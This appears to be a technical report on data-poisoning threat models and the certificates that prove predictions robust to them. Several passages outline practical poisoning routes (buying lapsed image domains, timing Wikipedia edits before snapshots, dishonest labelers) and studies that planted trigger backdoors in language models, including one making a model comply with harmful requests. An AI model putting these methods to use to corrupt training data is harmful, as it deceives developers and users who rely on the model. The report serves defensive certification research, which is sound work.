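# Threat models for data poisoning: adding, removing and modifying training points, and what each lets a certificate claim

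## Training data, poisoning and what a certificate states

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model predicts. A poisoning certificate is a proof that no corruption of a stated kind and size could have changed a particular prediction. Some of the earliest certificates, from 2019 and 2020, were for decision trees and linear classifiers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extended the idea to language models, using the example of an agent that proposes to transfer money through an external tool.

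### A learner, a training set and an attacker

In supervised learning, the training set $T$ is a collection of points, each of which pairs features (the pixels of an image, the words of an email) with a label ("seven", "spam"). The learner $L$ is the whole procedure that turns $T$ into a model. The model $L(T)$ is a function that takes a new input $x$ and returns a label, $L(T)(x)$.

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) uses a toy example. The training set $T$ has 13 points, each a number with a colour, white or black. The learner may use a single test of the form "is the number at most $c$?", and it picks the $c$ that leaves the two sides as uniform in colour as possible, which here is 10. Seven of the nine points at or below 10 are white and all four points above it are black, so the model labels the new input 5 white.

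Writing $L$ as a function assumes that the same $T$ always yields the same model. Neural-network training usually breaks that assumption because it starts from random weights and reads the data in random order. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, satisfy the assumption by sorting the data and fixing the random seed before training.

Attackers can tamper with $T$ because developers often collect training data from strangers. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) distinguish outsiders who leave corrupted material on the web for scrapers to collect from those who can send samples directly to a system that collects them, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from its conversations with users, and Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) list it as a real case of poisoning in *Wild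 Patterns Reloaded*. An attacker can poison a spam filter more subtly, by sending spam filled with words from legitimate mail. Those messages enter the training set with the label "spam", and the filter then gives legitimate mail a higher spam score.

In a triggerless attack, the attacker tampers only with the training data, and the resulting model misclassifies unaltered inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also adds a trigger to the input at prediction time. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vision system that fails to identify any person whose shirt has a certain symbol printed on it.

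One way to test how well a model resists poisoning is to attack it, but the outcome depends heavily on the set-up. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced two well-known triggerless attacks, which succeeded 92% and 88% of the time under conditions close to the original ones. When the victim's training included ordinary data augmentation (random flips and crops of the images), the rates fell to 51% and 19%. A defender who sees an attack fail therefore learns something about that attack in that set-up, but rather little about what the next attacker could do, which is why a proof is desirable.

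### The general form of a certificate

A proof requires a precise description of the attacker, called a threat model. Cinà and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to slip one malicious item past a detector or to make the whole system useless, and the attacker may want a particular wrong label or accept any. Knowledge ranges from the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the data, the model and the training algorithm, to black-box settings, where the attacker typically builds the poison against a substitute model and hopes that it transfers to the real one. Capability includes the changes that the attacker can make to the data.

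Someone designing an attack has to consider what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants, and which changes to the training set are permitted. A certificate depends only on the permitted changes, because its proof covers every training set they could produce. That includes the set an all-knowing attacker would choose, whatever label that attacker wanted. Below, "threat model" means which changes the attacker may make to the training set, and how many.

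Write $\Delta(T)$ for the perturbation set, which contains all the training sets a certificate has to cover, given a starting set $T$ and a threat model. The changes may be additions, removals or modifications of points, and the budget is the largest number (or share, or size) of changes that the threat model allows. A pointwise certificate for the input $x$ is a proof that

$$\forall\, T' \in \Delta(T): \quad L(T')(x) = L(T)(x).$$

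Suppose the threat model allows up to two of the 13 coloured points to be removed. The perturbation set then has $1 + 13 + 78 = 92$ members, and the direct way to certify the label of 5 is to train 92 trees and check that they all classify it as white. Drews and colleagues point out that the cut at 10 remains a best cut whichever two points are removed, and the share of white points below it never drops under 5/7. With 1,000 points and up to ten removals, there are around $10^{23}$ training sets. Retraining on each is infeasible, so certification methods are largely ways to avoid this enumeration.

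The formula holds $x$ fixed, but a backdoor attacker alters it. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) handles this by letting $x$ be the input with the trigger already in place. The proof then shows that changes to the training data do not affect the prediction on the triggered input. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, instead require the prediction to stay the same under every permitted joint change to the training set and the test input. This requirement is stronger because it compares the triggered input under altered data with the clean input under the original data, so it also rules out the case in which the trigger alone would have fooled an unpoisoned model.

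### Unchanged is not the same as correct

The formula does not use the true label of $x$, so if $L(T)$ misclassifies $x$, the certificate proves that every $L(T')$ gives it the same wrong label. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) makes the same point.

This guarantee is limited, but it is useful for decisions about individuals. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) discusses decisions about who receives a loan or parole. If the model turns down an applicant, a certificate establishes that nobody could have forced that particular refusal by changing training labels within the budget. It does not establish that the refusal was accurate or fair. A guarantee about average accuracy would still leave some fraction of applicants open to misclassification,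 without identifying them.

Because a certificate guarantees only that a prediction is unchanged, a learner can also be certified without being accurate. A learner that ignores its data and refuses everyone satisfies the formula for every $x$ and every perturbation set. Rosenfeld and colleagues plot this constant classifier as a reference line. Its accuracy is 50% on a balanced two-class task and 10% on a balanced ten-class one, however much of the training data is poisoned.

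### Sound and complete methods

A method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some $T'$ in the perturbation set would change. It is complete if it certifies every prediction that no such $T'$ would change. The method of training all 92 trees is both sound and complete.

Methods that scale tend to give up completeness. Antidote, a tool by Drews and colleagues, analyzes a whole family of training sets at once by tracking counts and intervals. Its intervals contain every value that retraining could produce, along with some that it could not. If the intervals allow only one label, the prediction is safe and Antidote certifies it. If they allow another label, the cause may be a real attack or just the extra values in the intervals. A prediction that an incomplete method fails to certify is therefore undecided and should not be counted as vulnerable.

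The terminology is not quite consistent. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reserves "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, and "certification" for methods that are sound but incomplete. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group a few months later, uses "certification" for a method that is both sound and complete.

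That method is, according to its inventors, the first sound and complete one for gradient-trained models. It encodes the permitted data changes, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A global solution is the worst attack that the threat model allows, so if it does not change the prediction, the prediction is certifiably safe. Problems of this type are NP-hard in general (no known algorithm solves all of them in reasonable time), and the experiments reach exact answers for small linear models. The guarantee also covers only one random initialisation and one ordering of the data, so retraining with a new seed would need a new proof.

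Weakening the attacker doesn't necessarily make exact robustness easy to compute. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove that finding the exact robustness of a test point is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers and an attacker who can change only labels. They instead compute a lower and an upper bound.

Some methods estimate a quantity by random sampling, so their certificates are sound only with high probability. Taking more samples reduces the chance of a false certificate but does not eliminate it.

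### Certified radius and certified accuracy

Let $\Delta_r(T)$ be the perturbation set for a budget of $r$ changes. A larger budget only adds members to it, so for each input there is a largest budget $r^*(x)$ up to which the prediction stays put (possibly without end, as with the constant classifier). The certified radius $\hat r(x)$ is the largest budget for which a given method proves this. Soundness means $\hat r(x) \le r^*(x)$, and completeness closes the gap. Attacks bound the same quantity from above: if someone changes the prediction with $k$ changes, then

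$$\hat r(x) \;\le\; r^*(x) \;\le\; k-1.$$

Levine and Feizi describe a certificate as a lower bound on the size of any attack that could corrupt the classification. A certified radius of 10 means a successful attack needs at least 11 changes.

To summarise a whole test set, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly predicted and certified at budget $r$. For $m$ test inputs $x_j$ with true labels $y_j$ this is

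$$\mathrm{CA}(r) = \frac{1}{m}\,\bigl|\{\,j : L(T)(x_j) = y_j \ \text{ and }\ \hat r(x_j) \ge r\,\}\bigr|.$$

Certified accuracy counts a certified prediction only if it matches the true label. This gives some protection against rewarding a constant classifier, whose certified accuracy never falls as the attack grows but starts out no better than guessing. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their method on Dogfish, a task of telling dogs from fish in photographs, with 1,800 training images. When they attacked an undefended model, they could change the prediction for more than 99% of the test images with at most 23 label flips each. Their classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% under the same threat model.

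Certified accuracy at $r$ is also a lower bound on ordinary accuracy after any single poisoning within the budget, since every input it counts stays correctly classified. The bound may well be pessimistic because, as Levine and Feizi note, the measure lets the attacker use the whole budget separately for each test input, and different inputs may require different poisoning. A real attacker who wants to corrupt many of one model's predictions has to do it with one training set.

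### Which learner the certificate is about

Antidote analyzes a standard decision-tree learner without changing it. Abstract Gradient Training does something similar for gradient-based training by computing a region that contains all the parameters the given procedure could reach under the permitted changes. In both cases, $L$ is a learner that someone might have used even without needing a certificate.

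Other work replaces $L$ with a learner that is easier to certify. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a simple linear classifier. They imagine flipping each training label at random with a small probability before training, and take the majority prediction over all the random flips. A few adversarial flips shift that vote only slightly, so a wide margin gives a radius, a number of adversarial flips that cannot change the prediction. Because the classifier is linear, they can bound the vote with a formula instead of sampling. Levine and Feizi divide the training set into parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. Rose and Oprea say the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning is to train an ensemble and use its majority vote.

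The proof for a voting method applies to the vote and gives no assurance about an ordinary network trained on the same data. Voting also usually lowers accuracy. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the label-flipping defence scores 94.5% without any attack, against 99.1% for the undefended classifier. A large radius from a voting method and a small one from Antidote therefore describe different learners, and the larger radius does not by itself show which model is better to deploy.

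A radius can mislead, even for the same learner and test input, because it doesn't specify which changes to the training data are allowed. Rose and Oprea observe that existing defences typically report a single number along a single axis of corruption. Two papers could both use sound methods and report "robust to 10 poisoned points", yet prove different theorems because their perturbation sets differ. One may prove that the prediction survives the removal of any ten points from data that may already contain poison. The other may start from clean data and prove that the prediction survives replacing any ten points with arbitrary ones.

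## The changes an attacker may make, and how they are counted

The kinds of change a threat model can allow are easier to compare on a small example. The training set $T$ has ten points, each with some features and a label, which is white for 7 points and black for 3. The learner ignores the features and returns the majority label, so it labels every input white. A tie counts as failure. White leads by four, and a change to the data matters only if it narrows that lead.

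In the definitions below, $T$ is the training set the changes start from. The next section covers whether that should be the clean set or the observed set.

### Points that enter and points that leave

For another training set $T'$, let $a = |T' \setminus T|$ be the number of points in $T'$ that are not in $T$, and let $b = |T \setminus T'|$ be the number of points in $T$ that are not in $T'$. So $a$ points came in and $b$ points went out. The perturbation sets for addition, removal and replacement with budget $r$ are

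$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Add}_r(T) &= \{T' : b = 0,\ a \le r\},\\
\mathrm{Rem}_r(T) &= \{T' : a = 0,\ b \le r\},\\
\mathrm{Rep}_r(T) &= \{T' : a = b \le r\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) defines the addition and removal sets in the same way but names them after the defects they would repair. The addition set is called MISS, because an analyst who suspects missing records has to consider larger datasets, and the removal set is called FAKE, because one who suspects fake records has to consider smaller datasets.

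In the example, $\mathrm{Rem}_3(T)$ has $1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176$ members. Even $\mathrm{Add}_1(T)$ is infinite if some feature can be any real number, so retraining on every member is impossible in principle.

Removing three white points leaves 4 white against 3 black, and removing a fourth produces a tie. Adding three black points gives 7 against 6, and adding a fourth produces a tie. The label therefore withstands 3 removals or 3 additions. Replacing a white point with a black one reduces white's lead by two, because white loses one point and black gains one. One replacement leaves 6 against 4 and two produce a tie, so the radius for replacements is 1.

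The majority rule has equal radii for addition and removal, but other learners may not. For example, a nearest-neighbor learner gives an input $x$ the label of the closest training point. If all seven white points lie closer to $x$ than any black one, an attacker who can only remove points must remove all seven to change the prediction, so it withstands six removals. But an attacker who can add points can change it with one black point placed closer to $x$ than any white one.

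### Changes to a point that stays

A label flip keeps a point's features and changes its label. $\mathrm{Flip}_r(T)$ contains every training set with the same features as $T$ and at most $r$ different labels. For the majority rule with two colours, a flip can shift the vote as much as a replacement can, so the radius is again 1.

To describe smaller changes, number the points and write $T = ((x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n))$. In one of the two threat models that Sosnin and colleagues define, the attacker picks at most $r$ of the points and changes each within fixed limits:

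$$\|x_i - x_i'\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad \|y_i - y_i'\|_q \le \nu .$$

The double bars denote a norm, a measure of the size of a change. For features, Sosnin and colleagues use $p = \infty$, which bounds every feature separately, so each pixel of an image may become at most $\varepsilon$ lighter or darker. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ leaves only label flips, and setting $\nu = 0$ leaves only clean-label attacks, which alter features but not labels. The majority rule withstands clean-label attacks of any size because its output does not depend on the features.

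Their other threat model is replacement. The new point need not resemble the old one, but it must lie in a bounded domain, such as the range of values a pixel can take. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough to cover that domain and the attacker can also change the label, the two threat models are the same.

Rose and Oprea set four limits: the number of corrupted training points, and the sizes of the changes to the features, the labels and the test input. Their attacker cannot add or remove points. They study a robustness region instead of a single radius. The region contains every combination of the four limits under which the prediction stays the same. It is harder to report than a single number, but it shows trade-offs that a single number can't show. For example, a prediction may withstand tiny changes to many points or large changes to a few.

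A different approach puts one norm budget on the whole dataset:

$$\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - x_i'\|_2^2\Bigr)^{1/2} \le \varepsilon .$$

Here the attacker may modify every training point, as long as the total change stays small. Levine and Feizi describe a smoothing method by Weber and colleagues that measures this change as a distance across all pixels of all training images. On 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, the largest certificate reported was 2 pixels. An attacker could make that whole change to one image or spread it evenly, which comes to about 0.018 of a pixel per image, since $2/\sqrt{13007} \approx 0.018$. In general, moving $r$ points by a distance $\varepsilon$ each makes a total change of $\varepsilon\sqrt{r}$.

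Limits on the size of a change make most sense where somebody inspects the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that attacks on curated datasets often tried to alter points in ways that human annotators would not notice, while attacks on uncurated datasets don't need to hide their changes. A certificate against faint changes to pixels therefore covers rather little of what an attacker can do to images that nobody looks at.

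A threat model can also restrict which points the attacker may change. Meyer and colleagues do this with a condition $g$ that every changed point must satisfy. Their example is a hiring dataset of nine people, each with a test score and a decision. If any one decision may be wrong, there are ten datasets to consider, counting the original. If the only possible error is the wrongful rejection of one Black applicant, there are three. Such a restriction can make a certificate much easier to obtain, but the certificate then depends on whether the analyst guessed correctly where the corruption lies.

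### One budget or several

An attacker who can both add and remove points needs a budget that covers mixtures. The most common choice is the symmetric distance, $a + b$, the number of points that are in one of the two training sets but not in both:

$$\mathrm{Sym}_r(T) = \{T' : a + b \le r\}.$$

Levine and Feizi use this count, and they note that a distorted point or a flipped label counts as two changes, because the old version is removed and the new one is added. In the example, each unit of symmetric distance reduces white's lead by at most one, so the label stays the same up to a symmetric distance of 3.

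Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, count differently. They limit

$$\max\{|T|, |T'|\} - |T \cap T'| ,$$

which is the smallest number of additions, removals and modifications that turns $T$ into $T'$. In the notation used here it equals $\max(a,b)$. A modified point costs one instead of two, because its departure and its arrival count together. With a budget of 3 under this rule, the attacker can take out three white points and put in three black ones, and black wins 6 to 4. The majority label withstands a budget of only 1. Nothing about the learner or the data has changed between the 3 and the 1.

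The alternative is to give each kind of change its own budget. In Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, the attacker may insert $r_{\mathrm{ins}}$ points, delete $r_{\mathrm{del}}$ and modify $r_{\mathrm{mod}}$. Their learner is a partition-and-vote scheme like Levine and Feizi's, in which a hash function (a fixed rule that turns a point's content into a number) assigns the training points to parts. In the basic version, where every point goes to exactly one part, the attacker can affect at most

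$$r_{\mathrm{ins}} + r_{\mathrm{del}} + 2\,r_{\mathrm{mod}}$$

parts. The factor of two arises because a modified point has new content and may therefore belong in a different part, so that one part loses a point and another gains one. The majority rule happens to have the same weights. White keeps its lead exactly when $r_{\mathrm{ins}} + r_{\mathrm{del}} + 2r_{\mathrm{mod}} \le 3$. It survives one addition together with one replacement, but two additions and one replacement produce a tie.

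Meyer and colleagues also combine kinds of change, each with its own limit and, optionally, its own condition on which points it may affect. The order of the changes then matters. Suppose the attacker may add one point, which must be labeled white, and may also flip one label. The attacker can put a new black point into the data by adding a white point and then flipping its label, but not by flipping first. Meyer and colleagues therefore apply additions first, then flips, then removals, because this order can produce every dataset that any other order can.

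The table collects the main definitions and what the majority label withstands under each.

| Threat model | Which $T'$ it allows | Majority label withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | $b = 0$, $a \le r$ | 3 |
| Removal | $a = 0$, $b \le r$ | 3 |
| Replacement | $a = b \le r$ | 1 |
| Label flip | same features, at most $r$ labels differ | 1 |
| Feature changes within a norm, per point or in total | same labels | any budget |
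| Symmetric distance | $a + b \le r$ | 3 |
| Larger of $a$ and $b$ | $\max(a,b) \le r$ | 1 |
| Separate budgets | at most $r_{\mathrm{ins}}$, $r_{\mathrm{del}}$, $r_{\mathrm{mod}}$ of each kind | $r_{\mathrm{ins}} + r_{\mathrm{del}} + 2r_{\mathrm{mod}} \le 3$ |

Some of these perturbation sets contain others. Writing $\mathrm{Max}_r$ for the sets with $\max(a,b) \le r$,

$$\mathrm{Add}_r,\ \mathrm{Rem}_r \ \subseteq\ \mathrm{Sym}_r \ \subseteq\ \mathrm{Max}_r \ \subseteq\ \mathrm{Sym}_{2r}, \qquad \mathrm{Flip}_r \ \subseteq\ \mathrm{Rep}_r \ \subseteq\ \mathrm{Max}_r .$$

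Modifications of at most $r$ points within a norm also lie inside $\mathrm{Rep}_r$. A certificate for a larger set also holds for every set inside it, so some budgets can be converted into others (a later section gives the rules). But any two of the sets for addition, removal and replacement have only $T$ itself in common, so a certificate against one of the three does not by itself imply anything about the other two.

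Jia and colleagues' results illustrate how much the kind of change can matter for a realistic learner. Their method, bagging, trains models on random samples of $k$ training points and takes a vote. Suppose there are 60,000 training points, $k = 100$, and the leading label has exactly 90% of the vote against 10% for the runner-up. For the same model and input, their formulas then certify the prediction against 957 changes if the attacker only removes points, 353 if the attacker only adds them, and 305 if the attacker only modifies them.

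### How each kind of change can happen

To add points, an attacker needs only an open channel, such as the public web or a chatbot that learns from its users. One person can open many accounts, so the number of added points need not reflect the number of attackers.

Carlini and colleagues found a practical way to modify training points. Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and people who train on the data download the images later. Some addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, and anyone who buys such a domain can serve any image there. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. The attacker can replace an image completely but cannot edit its caption, and cannot add or remove addresses. In the terms used above, this is a clean-label modification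 with no limit on how much each image changes. The attacker can choose among captions by choosing which domains to buy.

They also describe an attack on Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of its articles. Editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, but the snapshot process visits the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. The edit then stays in the snapshot even after editors revert it on the site.

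Label flips can come from crowdsourcing, where developers pay many people to label data and a dishonest worker can return wrong labels without changing the images or texts. Fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant, often relies on data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Researchers have not closely studied how feasible this would be.

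An attacker can remove training points by sending takedown requests to websites, asking a company to delete a user's records, or blocking an upload before anyone collects it. A defence against modification can also make removal possible. To protect against changed web pages, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of every image so that a downloader can detect any alteration. If the downloader discards images that fail the check, an attacker who controls the page can no longer modify the training point but can still remove it by altering the image.

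Some of these routes are harder for an attacker than others, which is an argument for separate budgets. A defender might reasonably believe that an attacker could publish a thousand pages but could get only ten of other people's pages taken down. A symmetric distance of 1,010 would cover that attacker, but also one who removes 1,010 points, and a method that guards against the second attacker will certify fewer predictions.

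### A set, a multiset or a list

Papers often define the training set in one line of notation, and that line can change what a budget means. Drews and colleagues, Meyer and colleagues, and Levine and Feizi treat it as a mathematical set, in which a second copy of a point has no effect. A multiset records how many times each point occurs, so a second copy counts as an addition. An attacker who can only repost the three existing black points cannot change the majority label if the data form a set, but can force a tie with four reposts if they form a multiset.

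The distinction rarely matters for photographs, because two photographs are almost never identical. It matters a great deal for a table with a few yes-or-no columns, where many people have identical rows. If the ten points have no features at all, the set shrinks to one white point and one black point, so white loses its majority before any attack.

A label flip can shrink a dataset that is treated as a set. Suppose one white and one black point have identical features. Flipping the white one makes it a duplicate of the black one, so the two merge, leaving nine members, and white leads 6 to 3 instead of 6 to 4. Meyer and colleagues require the flipped dataset to have as many members as the original, so their definition excludes this flip. Levine and Feizi assign a set of labels to each distinct set of features and count how many of these label sets the attacker has changed. They also checked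 that their image datasets contained no such duplicates. They sorted the original traffic-sign images rather than the resized versions, because resizing can make two different images identical.

Rose and Oprea treat the data as a list and count the positions at which the two versions differ, so order matters. Swapping two different entries counts as two changes, even though the data are unchanged as a set or multiset. Sosnin and colleagues assume that a poisoned point takes the exact place of the original in the training order, because gradient-based training processes the data in small batches, one after another, and the final model depends on that order.

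Removal fits poorly into a threat model that treats the training set as a list. If the third item is removed, every later item moves up one place, and most batches from there on have different contents. A method that counts changed positions would count a single removal as thousands of changes. This is probably one reason why list-based threat models tend to allow only replacement.

Levine and Feizi's sorting step avoids the difficulty because it makes the order depend only on which points are in the set. Reordering the data therefore has no effect on this defence. A removal still shifts the points that follow it, but only within one part of the partition, and the proof already assumes that the attacker fully controls the vote of any part whose contents have changed. A certificate for a fixed list covers reordering only if the number of displaced points is within the budget.

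A point's content alone determines which part it is assigned to, so a thousand exact copies of a poisoned point would all go to the same part and influence one vote. A multiset budget would count them as a thousand additions. This overstates the influence of an attacker who adds exact copies, but it is accurate for one who alters a few pixels in each copy, because the altered copies could go to many different parts.

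### A count or a share

For one fixed training set, a count and a share are interchangeable, so three of ten points is 30%. But the base of the percentage has to be clear, because three points added to ten are 30% of the original set and 23% of the enlarged set.

The two measures scale differently with the size of the dataset. If the example grows to 700 white and 300 black points, the majority label withstands 399 removals or 199 label flips, up from 3 and 1. As shares of the dataset, these radii rise from 30% to 39.9% and from 10% to 19.9%, and they stay below 40% and 20% however large the dataset becomes, provided the label proportions stay the same. The share is therefore the more stable measure for the majority rule, and collecting more data of the same kind forces an attacker to make proportionally more changes.

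Language models appear to behave differently, at least under some attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The main runs used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data per parameter, so the amount of data grew in proportion to model size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, with three random seeds for each configuration and some extra runs on more or less data for the two smaller sizes.

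The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Success was measured by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text, and the rises exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the larger model.

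Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Fine-tuning gave a similar result for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. However, packing many poisoned examples into the same batch raised the number required, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The pretraining runs from scratch tested only one fairly crude behaviour, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether a constant number would suffice for subtler behaviour in much larger models.

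If the result holds more widely, stating the attacker's budget as a share of the training data can be badly misleading. Earlier work on poisoning during pretraining had assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, but 250 were enough. A defender who considers 155,000 documents implausible might wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Any sound certificate for these models and triggered inputs would have to cover fewer than 250 added documents.

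Sometimes, though, a share is a better measure than a count. Domains lapse throughout an old dataset, so a dataset with more addresses offers an attacker more of them to buy. Carlini and colleagues put the price of 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images, or 40,000 images, at $60. A share describes this attacker's capability fairly well, while a count suits an attacker who writes web pages by hand.

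### Budgets in time

Both measures assume that the defender can put a limit on the number of poisoned points. Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), doubt that this is realistic for data from the internet, where an attacker can always post more and can pose as many users. Existing defences often tolerate poisoning of only about 0.1% of the dataset, which an attacker with easy access can quickly exceed. Wang and Feizi therefore limit when the attacker is active and leave the number of points unlimited.

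Every point in their model has a birth date, the time at which it becomes available for collection. The attacker may add and remove any number of points. If $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$ are the earliest and latest birth dates among these points, and $t_{\mathrm{end}}$ is the time when data collection ends, then

$$\text{earliness} = t_{\mathrm{end}} - t_{\min} + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\max} - t_{\min} + 1 .$$

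Earliness is how long before the end of collection the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted. A budget of $\tau$ days of earliness covers every training set that agrees with $T$ outside the last $\tau$ days, and a budget of $\tau$ days of duration covers every one that agrees with $T$ outside some window of $\tau$ consecutive days. The second perturbation set contains the first, because the last $\tau$ days are one such window.

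Suppose the ten points of the example arrived one a day, the white ones on days 1 to 7 and the black ones on days 8 to 10. The majority rule now has no robustness, since an attacker who is active only on day 10 can add four black points and force a tie. One way to withstand such an attacker is to give each day a single vote, decided by that day's points. White still wins 7 to 3, but an attacker with one day can change only one vote. An attack that starts four days before the end can reach days 7 to 10, three of which already vote black, so white wins 6 to 4. Starting five days before the end produces a tie. If the attacker can choose any window, two days among the first seven are enough for a tie. The label thus withstands an earliness of 4 and a duration of 1.

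Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, is a general version of this. It trains one model per period on the data of the last $m$ periods and takes a vote among the most recent models. An attack with an earliness of $\tau$ periods can affect at most $\tau$ of the models, while one with a duration of $\tau$ periods can affect up to $\tau + m - 1$, because later models still train on the poisoned periods. Wang and Feizi test it on 191,939 news headlines from 71 months, about 2,700 a month on average. With a budget of one month, an attacker can therefore remove about 2,700 genuine headlines and add any number of false ones.

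Measuring an attack by earliness and duration depends on the birth dates. Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker cannot set these directly, so no poisoned point can have a date from before the attack began. An attacker can still influence dates by waiting, or by blocking a genuine upload and submitting the same content later. The assumption is plausible for news headlines with publication dates. It fails for the lapsed domains that Carlini and colleagues studied if the defender dates each image by when its address entered the list, because a new owner can put a new image behind an address that has been listed for years. Dating each image by when the defender first downloaded that content would restore the assumption, but would make much of an old dataset look new. Under either dating scheme, an attacker who has posted a little poison every month for years exceeds any short budget of earliness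 or duration, even if the total is only a few hundred points.

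## Clean set or observed set: where the certificate starts

The definitions above describe changes to a starting set $T$, which can be either of two training sets. The clean set $C$ is the training set as it would have been without the attacker. The observed set $O$ is the one the defender holds. An attack turns $C$ into $O$, so $O \in \Delta(C)$ if the attack is within the threat model. If nobody attacked, $O = C$.

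Defenders usually have only $O$. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) describes a defender who doesn't know how many examples the attacker changed, which ones, or which test input the attacker is targeting. Inspecting the data doesn't reliably recover $C$. The paper cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned examples with altered features but unchanged labels.

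A researcher working with a benchmark, by contrast, treats it as the clean set $C$, and every observed set $O$ is hypothetical. Published definitions start from either set. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* starts from the clean set: if the model trained on $C$ labels $x$ correctly, so does the model trained on any version of $C$ with at most $r_x$ poisoned examples. Drews and colleagues start from the observed set, and the perturbation set for their verifier Antidote contains every training set the attacker "could have possibly started from".

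### Running the attack backwards

A certificate computed from the clean set covers every training set that the attacker could produce, and $O$ is one of them. A defender who starts from $O$ doesn't know which set the attacker started from, and so has to consider every set from which a permitted attack leads to $O$. Call this the reverse perturbation set:

$$\Delta^{-1}(O) = \{S : O \in \Delta(S)\}.$$

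The certificate from the observed set is then

$$\forall\, S \in \Delta^{-1}(O): \quad L(S)(x) = L(O)(x).$$

Suppose the attacker may add up to $r$ points. A set $S$ is a possible starting point if $O$ contains all of $S$ and at most $r$ points besides. From the defender's side, $S$ is then $O$ with at most $r$ points taken out:

$$O \in \mathrm{Add}_r(S) \iff S \subseteq O \ \text{ and }\ |O \setminus S| \le r \iff S \in \mathrm{Rem}_r(O).$$

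So the reverse of addition is removal, and swapping $S$ and $O$ in the same line shows that the reverse of removal is addition.

In the other threat models, going from $S$ to $O$ adds $a$ points and removes $b$, so going from $O$ back to $S$ adds $b$ and removes $a$. Swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the condition for replacement ($a = b \le r$), symmetric distance ($a + b \le r$) or the larger of the two counts ($\max(a,b) \le r$), so these threat models are the same in both directions. So are label flips, and so are feature changes within a norm, because the distance from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ is the same as the distance back. With separate budgets, the limits on insertions and deletions swap. For example, a defender who fears that someone published up to 1,000 pages and got up to ten others taken down has to consider training sets that lack up to 1,000 of the observed points and contain up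 to ten unknown ones.

Meyer and colleagues define the datasets to be covered as those that could have existed without the bias, and the names they use, MISS and FAKE, reflect the reversal. The general rule and the three complications that follow are this report's own inferences from the definitions.

Some threat models allow changes in only one direction, so it matters whether the certificate starts from the clean set or the observed set. In Meyer and colleagues' hiring example, the suspected error is the wrongful rejection of a Black applicant. The analyst therefore has to turn rejections back into acceptances, and the condition $g$ picks out Black applicants whom the observed data list as rejected. Applying the error to the observed data would turn more acceptances into rejections and cover the wrong datasets. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) certifies training under constraints that can link several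 data points, and its perturbations can also represent innocent measurement errors. If people only ever understate their income, an analyst has to lower the incomes when starting from the true values but raise them when starting from the recorded ones.

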